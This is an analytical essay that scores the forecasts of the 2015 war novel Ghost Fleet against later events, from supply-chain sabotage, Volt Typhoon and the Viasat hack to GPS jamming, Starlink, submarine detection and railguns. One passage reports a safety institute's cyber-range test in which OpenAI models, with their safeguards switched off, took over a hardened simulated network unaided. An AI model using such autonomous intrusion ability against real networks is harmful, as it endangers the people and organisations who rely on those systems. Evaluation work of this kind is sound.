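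The most famous allegation is from October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny spy chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources. All three companies denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cybersecurity agency said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and expanded on it in 2021, but nobody has produced an altered board for independent examination. Until somebody does, the story shouldn't count as evidence for the novel's forecast. Even if true, it concerned an extra part soldered onto a board for spying, which is different from a flaw inside a fighter jet's own chips.

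States have sold rigged equipment before. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged its products so the two agencies could read other governments' messages. The closest match to the novel's timing came in Lebanon on 17 September 2024, when thousands of Hezbollah pagers exploded almost at once. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put some of them through airport scanners and found nothing.

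The pager attack proves that a state can get sabotaged devices past inspection and into an enemy's hands, then trigger them together months later, a part of the novel that many readers would have found far-fetched in 2015. The attack doesn't prove that a flaw in a chip's logic would work as well, because Israel controlled the production of a simple finished product and sold it to a group with few trustworthy suppliers. In the novel, the Directorate has to corrupt components that other companies will test, combine and install in an aircraft.

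It is too early to judge the claim that sabotaged chips will cripple American weapons. Sabotage on the scale the novel describes looks unlikely, although one successful hack of one widely used chip is easier to imagine. The Pentagon can't remove the risk by making all its chips itself. A Defense Science Board task force found that the capital cost of a government-owned chip factory was unaffordable, and recommended using commercial factories under a strategy that did not rely on trust alone.

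### Planted access and the first strike

The novel's cyberattacks also depend on the attacker getting in before the war. Singer told Weinberger, the national security editor of The Intercept, that in one early scene the attackers use radio waves to cross an air gap, the physical separation between a secure computer and outside networks. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had already revealed that America's National Security Agency could do this, so the novel only had to imagine the method being used against the United States.

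Ghost Fleet's forecast that China would plant access to American systems before a war is among its most accurate. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, including some on Guam, and had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The group was hard to notice because it mostly used administrative tools already on the systems. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, since many of the networks had little value for spying.

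Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese espionage campaign that became public later in 2024, is often mentioned alongside it. Its hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected call records and some politicians' communications. The same access might be useful in a war, but there is much less evidence that China sought it for that purpose. Singer and Cole cited both campaigns in 2025 as signs of "a catastrophic status quo", which blurs the distinction between spying and preparing for war.

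The novel deserves only partial credit even for anticipating Volt Typhoon, because the head of the NSA had told Congress in November 2014 that China could already shut down parts of the American power grid. Still, Volt Typhoon is a long, documented campaign against named kinds of infrastructure, and no one could show evidence of such a campaign at the time.

In the novel, a disabling first strike by cyberattack leaves the leadership in Washington without information as the shooting starts. Singer and Cole were still warning on the radio programme The World (2020) that the opening battles of a world war would probably be silent. Singer has since made a more plausible forecast than the novel's. In the McCrary Institute's *How Storytelling Shapes Strategy*, recorded about a decade after the novel, he expected repeated attacks that might disable a water system in Nevada one day and an Air Force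 network on Guam another, with each coming back while something else failed. He said American networks are too varied for everything to go down at once.

The closest wartime test supports the correction. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent commands that wiped the modems' memory. The attack left the satellite unharmed, but tens of thousands of modems stopped working across Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines.

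The attack's timing resembled that in *Ghost Fleet*, but Ukraine's commanders kept control of their forces. A senior Ukrainian official first called the attack a huge loss for communications, then later explained that the army had mainly relied on landlines, with the satellite link as a backup. A surprise cyberattack on a military network therefore scores as real. The claim that such an attack can paralyse the United States remains open until the end of 2029, though the best available evidence is against it.

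### Hackers who are not people

In Ghost Fleet, people do the hacking, from a Chinese militia based in universities to the activist collective Anonymous. Singer doubted that such groups would stay out of a major war, and said the people he spoke to at US Cyber Command weren't even thinking about that possibility. He was right that they would take part. Within days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Anonymous declared a cyberwar on Russia and Ukraine's government recruited a volunteer "IT Army" online. But their attacks mostly knocked websites offline for a while, and none was as decisive as the hacking in the novel.

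The novel did not foresee hacking by AI. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026, in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", that these two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and nobody had deliberately left a way in, so the models found one through original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

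The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. A military network in wartime would have defenders, and some of its most important parts are not connected to anything a model could reach. Even so, the low cost of the attack in this test makes the novel's picture look dated. If attacks on real, defended networks become nearly as cheap and need as little human help, a country's supply of talented hackers, which Singer and Cole treat as a wartime resource, will matter much less.

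### Lasers and missiles in orbit

In the novel, the Directorate blinds American forces by firing a laser from a Chinese space station. China now has a permanently crewed station, Tiangong, which it finished assembling in 2022, but its plan to build one was public long before the novel came out. There is no public evidence that the station carries a weapon.

Real tests of anti-satellite weapons have been cruder than the novel's laser. China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile in 2007 and left more than 3,000 trackable pieces in orbit. The United States hit one of its own satellites in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their docked capsules. A laser would be attractive because it could disable a satellite without creating debris that might hit the attacker's own space station.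 American intelligence agencies believe that China has ground-based lasers that can interfere with satellites' sensors.

Distance is a problem for the novel's version. Even a perfect laser beam spreads, and the width of the spot it makes is roughly

width ≈ 2.44 × λ × L / D

where λ is the light's wavelength, L the distance to the target and D the width of the mirror that aims it. Take a wavelength of one millionth of a metre, a one-metre mirror and a powerful 100-kilowatt laser. At 500 kilometres the spot is about 1.2 metres wide and some fifty times as intense as sunlight, which could do real damage. GPS satellites fly about 20,000 kilometres up, far above Tiangong's orbit of around 400. At that range the spot is nearly 50 metres wide and delivers about 3% of the intensity of sunlight. A laser on a station like Tiangong could threaten spy satellites that pass nearby, but it would hardly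 warm a GPS satellite.

The date for the novel's orbital laser has therefore not yet passed, but the weapon probably won't exist by 2029. In this case, the criticism that the novel's technology works like magic seems fair.

### Losing GPS without losing satellites

Singer warned in 2015 that the US military totally depended on GPS, and noted that the Naval Academy was teaching celestial navigation again. The warning has held up well. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that American GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted.

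The Russians did this from the ground. GPS signals are so weak when they reach the Earth that a modest transmitter can drown them out nearby, and a more sophisticated one can imitate them and give a false position. Jamming is local, and an army can move away from it, find the jammer or use weapons that navigate by other means. Losing the satellites would be worse because it would affect users everywhere. The novel gets no hit for the method and only a partial one for the effect, since North Korea was jamming GPS in South Korea years before publication.

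Ghost Fleet's biggest miss in space is its failure to foresee large satellite constellations. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has thousands of small satellites in low orbit. An enemy who shot down ten of them would achieve almost nothing, and SpaceX can launch replacements faster than anyone is likely to build the missiles to destroy them. Starlink terminals began to reach Ukraine within days of the attack on Viasat, and Ukrainian units came to depend on them for communications and flying drones.

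This was only just foreseeable under the rule of the real, since Musk announced Starlink in January 2015, when the novel was nearly finished. In an interview about aircraft carriers that year, Cole said that many small satellites could do much of the work of one that cost billions. But the plot depends on China knocking out a few expensive satellites on the first day. It would be harder to start a war that way now, at least for communications. Starlink has its own weak points, including the software that every satellite shares. A fault in that software cut service worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, including at the Ukrainian front.

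### The space-obsessed billionaire

In the novel, a billionaire with his own spacecraft joins the war on America's side and mounts a raid in orbit. In 2025, Singer and Cole wrote of an "eccentric space-obsessed billionaire inserting himself into U.S. national security". The description plainly fits Musk, who by then had supplied a foreign army's communications and spent several months cutting staff and spending across the US government.

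It is less impressive as a forecast because the novel had a living model in Musk. He had sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete for military launches, and the Air Force certified SpaceX to carry national security satellites in May 2015, a month before the novel came out. Going from launching the Pentagon's satellites to influencing its wars was not a large step.

The novel also oversimplifies the politics of relying on a billionaire. Its billionaire is an adventurer with a spacecraft who helps. In 2022 Musk helped Ukraine by sending Starlink terminals, but he then refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying that it would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A private citizen could make that decision because he owned a network that an army could not easily replace, which is a more important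 kind of power than the one Singer and Cole imagined.

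## The causes, course and end of the war

For *Ghost Fleet*, Singer and Cole also had to invent a reason for the war, allies for each side and an ending. These political predictions were more likely to be wrong than the technological ones, because Singer and Cole could check a weapon against a prototype but had nothing comparable to check a coup in Beijing against.

### Rivalry between great powers

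The book's safest political claim was that rivalry with China would replace terrorism as America's main security concern. Singer and Cole recalled in 2025 that when they began writing in 2012, most of the security establishment expected more counterterrorism and hoped to make China a partner. Jacobsen quotes the national strategy in force when the book came out, which "welcomes the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China".

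That changed within three years. In its 2018 defence strategy, the Pentagon named competition between states, not terrorism, as the primary concern. Under President Biden, the Pentagon called China the "pacing challenge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'*.

The claim is a hit and moderately surprising, since Singer and Cole were early but not alone. President Obama had announced a "pivot" to Asia in 2011, Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and the US military strategy published the day after the novel described the chance of war with a major power as low but growing. The official tone has softened lately. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes relations as stronger than in many years, though it also describes China's top military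 strategy as focused on overcoming the United States.

### Russia and China

Singer pointed out in 2015 that Russia and China had signed more than 30 agreements within a few months and held joint exercises as far away as the Mediterranean. The novel therefore deserves no credit for predicting joint exercises alone, but it deserves some for anticipating closer cooperation. Trade between the two countries rose from about $68 billion in 2015 to about $245 billion in 2024, and their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019. Singer also called Russia a junior partner that didn't want to admit it, which looks even more accurate now that Russia relies on China for much of its trade and many of the parts in its weapons.

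In the novel, Russia and China go much further, secretly planning a war and fighting it together. The nearest public evidence is a set of leaked Russian documents, which RUSI analysed in 2025, describing a deal to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. The deal could help China invade Taiwan, but it is far less than a joint campaign. Unlike North Korea, China has not sent troops to fight for Russia in Ukraine.

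The secrecy of China and Russia's joint planning is harder to believe than their alliance. Robert Farley, a political scientist who reviewed the book for The Diplomat, objected that two countries could hardly work out joint operations without American intelligence noticing. Events have supported him. American officials warned publicly for weeks that Russia was about to invade Ukraine in 2022, even though Russia was planning that attack largely by itself. The forecast of closer ties between China and Russia was a modest success. The date for their joint war against the United States has not yet arrived, but such a war is unlikely.

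### The Party, NATO and Hawaii

In the novel, businessmen and military officers replace the Chinese Communist Party. The Party remains in power and has tightened its control over both groups. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals, including some removals not previously public. The Pentagon lists Party control first among the interests that Beijing will not negotiate over. The novel's forecast has three years left to come true, but events are moving in the opposite direction.

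NATO dissolves in the novel, but it has actually grown from 28 members in 2015 to 32. Greenland also helps the novel's fleet get through the Arctic, and in return the United States recognises its independence from Denmark. President Trump's demands that Denmark give up Greenland have strained NATO, but the alliance still exists, and wanting to own Greenland is almost the reverse of recognising its independence. A generous scorer could still count the strain in the forecast's favour.

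Jacobsen calls the occupation of Hawaii "outlandish", and the distances involved support his view. The Pentagon says Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, or up to about 3,700 kilometres, while Honolulu is roughly 8,000 kilometres from Shanghai. China does have one missile, the DF-27, whose maximum range covers Hawaii and which has an anti-ship version, according to Erickson. Singer deserves some credit for choosing in 2015 the shorter-range DF-21, also designed to hit ships, as the most important Chinese technology in the book.

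Missiles could damage Hawaii, but occupying it would require ships to keep supplying an army across the Pacific under threat from any submarines and aircraft America had left. The Pentagon describes China's military focus as the chain of islands running from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, and says China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The forecast that China will occupy Hawaii is not yet due, but it is among the novel's political claims least likely to come true.

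### China's navy in 2030

In a 2015 interview reprinted on the book's website, Singer said China's navy "is planned to have" 415 ships by 2030, including 4 aircraft carriers and 99 submarines. The National Interest's *Watch Out, America* (2015) gives the same figures as a prediction by James Fanell, a former US Navy intelligence officer, though Singer's wording suggests a Chinese plan.

Fanell's forecast of 415 Chinese ships in 2030 can't be judged right or wrong until someone counts the 2030 fleet by the same categories. Pentagon figures reproduced in Erickson (2025) put the fleet at over 370 ships and forecast 435 by 2030, which is close to Fanell's total but counts different ships. Fanell's total includes 111 small missile craft, without which it drops to 304. The Pentagon leaves out about 60 such craft but includes minehunters and supply ships, for which Fanell's list has no category.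 A third count, in the EurAsian Times, covers only armed vessels above 1,000 tonnes and lists 234 for China and 219 for the United States.

The carriers and submarines are easier to check. Chomsky reports in *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks* that China commissioned its third carrier, the *Fujian*, in November 2025. Singer's forecast of four by 2030 was a good one and may prove low, since China needs only one more to reach it and, according to the latest Pentagon report, aims to have nine by 2035.

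Ninety-nine submarines looks too high. Signpost News' *China's Navy Set to Overtake US in Key Domains by 2035* attributes a projection of up to 80 by the mid-2030s to the same Pentagon report. The higher figure was once credible, since CSBA's *Forbes Says China's Submarine Fleet Will Double United States' in a Decade* gives an estimate of 80 to 100 between 2025 and 2030.

The gap between the US and Chinese navies is narrowing, according to *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Singer was right about this trend, but he was repeating what naval analysts had already identified.

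### Finding submarines by their glow

The Directorate can risk war partly because it can find American nuclear submarines from space by their Cherenkov radiation, the faint bluish light that charged particles give off when they move through water faster than light travels in water.

A submarine is much harder to detect than a pool. Its reactor has enough shielding for a crew to live near it for months, so little radiation reaches the sea. The sea also glows by itself. *Detection of Marine Borne Radioactive Sources Report* (Johns, Archambault and colleagues, 2022), from an American national laboratory, assumes that natural radioactive potassium decays 12 times per second in each litre of seawater, and that each decay produces about 75 Cherenkov photons. This amounts to about 900,000 photons a second in every cubic metre, not counting sunlight and glowing plankton.

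Their equation for a light detector can be simplified to

share of photons caught = *T* × *σ* / (4π*D*²)

where *T* is the fraction that gets through the water, *σ* the detector's area and *D* its distance. Suppose a submarine is under 200 metres of the clearest ocean water, which lets through about 2% of blue light, and a satellite 500 kilometres up has a one-square-metre telescope. If radiation from the submarine produced a trillion photons a second, the telescope would catch roughly one every three minutes. A cube of ordinary seawater about 100 metres on each side produces just as many.

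Johns and colleagues modelled detectors in the sea, not on satellites, and tested the idea in a tube of water, with a radioactive source 6 and then 30 inches from the sensor. They concluded that they had neither shown the method to be viable nor disproved it. If this was the state of the research in 2022, a working system in orbit seems a poor fit for the rule of the real in 2015.

Reactors also emit antineutrinos, which no shielding can stop, but these particles pass through detectors almost as easily. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculated that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would detect a passing submarine about half the time, from an average of fewer than two particles. Similar performance across the gap between Greenland and Britain would require about 133 such detectors.

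The broader worry that China could find American submarines is sound. Demarest (2026), in *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage*, reports a congressional commission's finding that this is China's most immediate undersea priority. The commission's chairman said the United States still had an edge, though a less decisive one. Chinese researchers also claim they can detect a submarine from above by other means, even when it is moving at only two knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *CSSC Researchers Claim to Track Fast Moving Submarines From Above*. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the emerging technologies and found that only the use of AI to process sounds from underwater microphones could improve detection. He thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely for decades. The novel's detector therefore almost certainly won't exist by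 the time the story is set, which is still in the future.

### The railgun

America wins the war with the second device. During the fighting, the Navy refits the USS *Zumwalt*, a stealthy destroyer, with an electromagnetic railgun. In Jacobsen's summary, the story "literally ends with a railgun round penetrating a decisive target".

A railgun has two parallel metal rails. Current runs up one, across a conductor behind the projectile and back down the other, and the magnetic field drives the projectile forward with a force

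*F* = ½ *L*′ *I*²

where *I* is the current and *L*′ depends on the shape of the rails. Heating of the rails also grows with the square of the current, so a more powerful shot does more damage to the barrel. In 2010 a Navy test gun on land fired a shot with 33 megajoules of energy, which means the weapon existed at the lowest level five years before the novel.

In the novel, a scientist rescues the railgun by solving its power problem. Power was probably not the main obstacle on the *Zumwalt*, which can generate 78 megawatts. Firing ten 32-megajoule shots a minute takes about 5 megawatts, or 16 if two-thirds of the energy is wasted. Barrel wear was harder to solve, and missiles had a much longer range. The US Navy stopped funding the railgun in 2021 to spend the money on other weapons, including hypersonic missiles, and has since replaced the *Zumwalt*'s two large guns with launch tubes for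 those missiles.

Singer and Cole count the Navy's cancellation of its railgun programme as a Ghost Fleet moment because they think it came too early. The novel predicts that a railgun will be ready for combat in the 2020s, and the cancellation made that much less likely. It doesn't by itself contradict the plot, since the fictional ship gets its gun only after the war begins. But it would support the novel only if the gun would otherwise have worked, which nobody has shown.

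No American warship carries a railgun as of December 2026. The new class of battleship that Trump announced a year earlier is planned to have one, but the first ship isn't due before the 2030s. Japan test-fired a railgun from a ship in 2023 and work on the technology continues, but the weapon is not in service and has had no effect in war.

### Why would China attack?

Farley finished the novel with "no idea why China went to war". He could find no specific grievance or pressure at home, and the closest thing to a reason was the submarine detector. Even the Russian characters seem not to know why they are fighting. But Brendan Thomas-Noone, reviewing the book for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought it did "an able job" of explaining the war through nuclear terrorism, financial crisis and competition for resources.

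These reviewers were looking for different things. The background that Thomas-Noone lists explains why America is weaker and China stronger, but not why a government whose economy depends on trade would gamble everything on a surprise attack. Cole's own answer in 2015 was that the Directorate sees war as a quick way to gain the position it feels China deserves. That motive would fit almost any rising power in almost any year, so it gives a forecaster nothing to watch for. Taiwan would have supplied a specific dispute, with a location and warning signs.

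Farley also complained that the Directorate has none of the bureaucratic failures that hamper the Americans. Real Chinese forces do have such failures. The Pentagon has confirmed that the first submarine of China's new Zhou class sank at its pier while preparing for sea trials.

### Many plausible steps

Eric Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the US Air Force, made the most useful criticism for scoring the novel as a forecast. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet*, he accepted that each Chinese success and each American failure might be fairly likely, but wrote that relying on all of them together is like forecasting "head after head after head" in coin tosses.

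He gave no figures, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the plot needs ten conditions, each with a 70% chance and each independent of the others:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

The whole story then has a chance of about 3%, although every step was more likely than not.

Assuming independence is probably too harsh, because the failures could share causes. For example, there might be an even chance that American security is generally lax, with each condition having a 95% chance if it is and a 45% chance if it isn't. Each condition would still have a 70% chance on average, but the chance of all ten would be about 30% instead of 3%. Someone who believes that the same careless procurement system produced the bad chips, weak networks and fragile satellites can reasonably reject the 3% estimate.

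Even if its events share causes, the full plot can't be more likely than the least likely event it requires. If the Directorate needs the submarine detector, and that has a 1% chance, the war as written has at most a 1% chance, however good the rest of the research is.

Murphy also argued that the nearly 400 notes in *Ghost Fleet* increase a reader's confidence without making the story any more probable. Psychologists have similarly found that detail makes a story easier to believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a 1982 experiment in which professional forecasters estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. A second group estimated the chance of the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland and gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

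Still, any detailed account of the future is improbable, even one that turns out to be true. Murphy's argument is a strong reason not to treat this plot as a prediction. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of some war between the two countries, which could start in many other ways.

### The missing nuclear risk

Singer told Gizmodo in 2015 that a war between the United States and China could stay conventional because both militaries planned for conventional war, as the Americans and Soviets had, and because leaders might choose not to use nuclear weapons. But the Americans and Soviets never fought the war they planned, so their plans can't show that it would have stayed conventional.

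The war in Ukraine is better evidence for Singer. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for months, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. So invading a nuclear power does not always start a nuclear war.

Keeping the novel's war conventional would require much more restraint than that. America loses a whole state and its Pacific fleet, and China can find and destroy the missile submarines that are supposed to guarantee American retaliation. An attack on those submarines would put pressure on a president to use the remaining nuclear weapons before losing them too. China's ability to find the submarines makes the Directorate confident enough to attack, but it also makes a purely conventional war harder to believe.

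Thomas-Noone, who liked the book, thought it "rather meekly explained away" the nuclear danger. He cites a scene in which a pilot sees missiles falling on an American naval force and decides they can't be nuclear because China would then have sent only one. He points out that China might send several if it expected the fleet to shoot some down. Only such a war could test the claim that the Directorate would refrain from using nuclear weapons, but the novel gives little reason to believe it.

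### How the war ends

Jacobsen calls the novel "starkly astrategic". In his reading, grit and superior technology win a battle, and the story assumes that the battle settles the war. In 2025, Singer and Cole replied to the charge of techno-optimism by saying they hoped readers would learn to balance new tools with the human lessons of war. This only partly answers the charge, because the ending vindicates faith in a gun that the real Navy gave up on.

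Singer did make one good point about how such a war might go when he warned in 2015 that leaders on both sides imagined a "short" and "sharp" conflict, as leaders had in 1914. Russia expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 and was still fighting in November 2026. That war is also evidence against another part of the novel's ending, in which public opposition to the fighting leads to a coup and Russia breaks up. The mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin did mutiny in June 2023, but he gave up within a day, and Russia has stayed intact despite far heavier losses than most people would have expected it to bear.

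Jacobsen found that *2034* and *White Sun War* also needed a contrived rescue to stop the fighting. He suspects this reflects reality more than weak imagination, because such a war would have no clear end.

The best defence of *Ghost Fleet* is that it works as a stress test. Cole compared it in 2015 to a red-team exercise, in which people play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. A navy can learn from asking how it would fight without GPS, even if nobody ever invades Hawaii. This defence answers Murphy well on chips, networks and satellites, where the weaknesses are real and fixing them would help in many wars. It works less well for the submarine detector, since preparing for a sensor that may be physically impossible could take money from preparing for more likely threats. A stress test should also look hard for flaws in the tester's own solutions, which the novel does too little of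 with its railgun.

### The fight inside America

The novel has only a few scenes of information war and political division inside the United States, and Singer and Cole said they would include far more if they rewrote the book now. A young guard at a port films the start of the attack on his phone, and his followers learn of the war before officials in Washington do. Isolationist politicians under foreign influence are willing to accept defeat, and Singer and Cole had a designer make a propaganda poster for the movement.

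*Ghost Fleet* could have included much more online propaganda without breaking its "rule of the real". The month the novel came out, the *New York Times Magazine* described a Russian "troll farm", an office full of people paid to post propaganda under false names. A year later, Russia used the same organisation to interfere in the American presidential election.

The gap also makes the American recovery too easy. Technology companies, retailers, hackers and old sailors rally to win back Hawaii, and the isolationists never seriously threaten the effort. A real enemy would try to set those groups against each other from the first day. Singer covered the subject in *LikeWar* (2018), a nonfiction book about social media as a weapon, written with Emerson Brooking.
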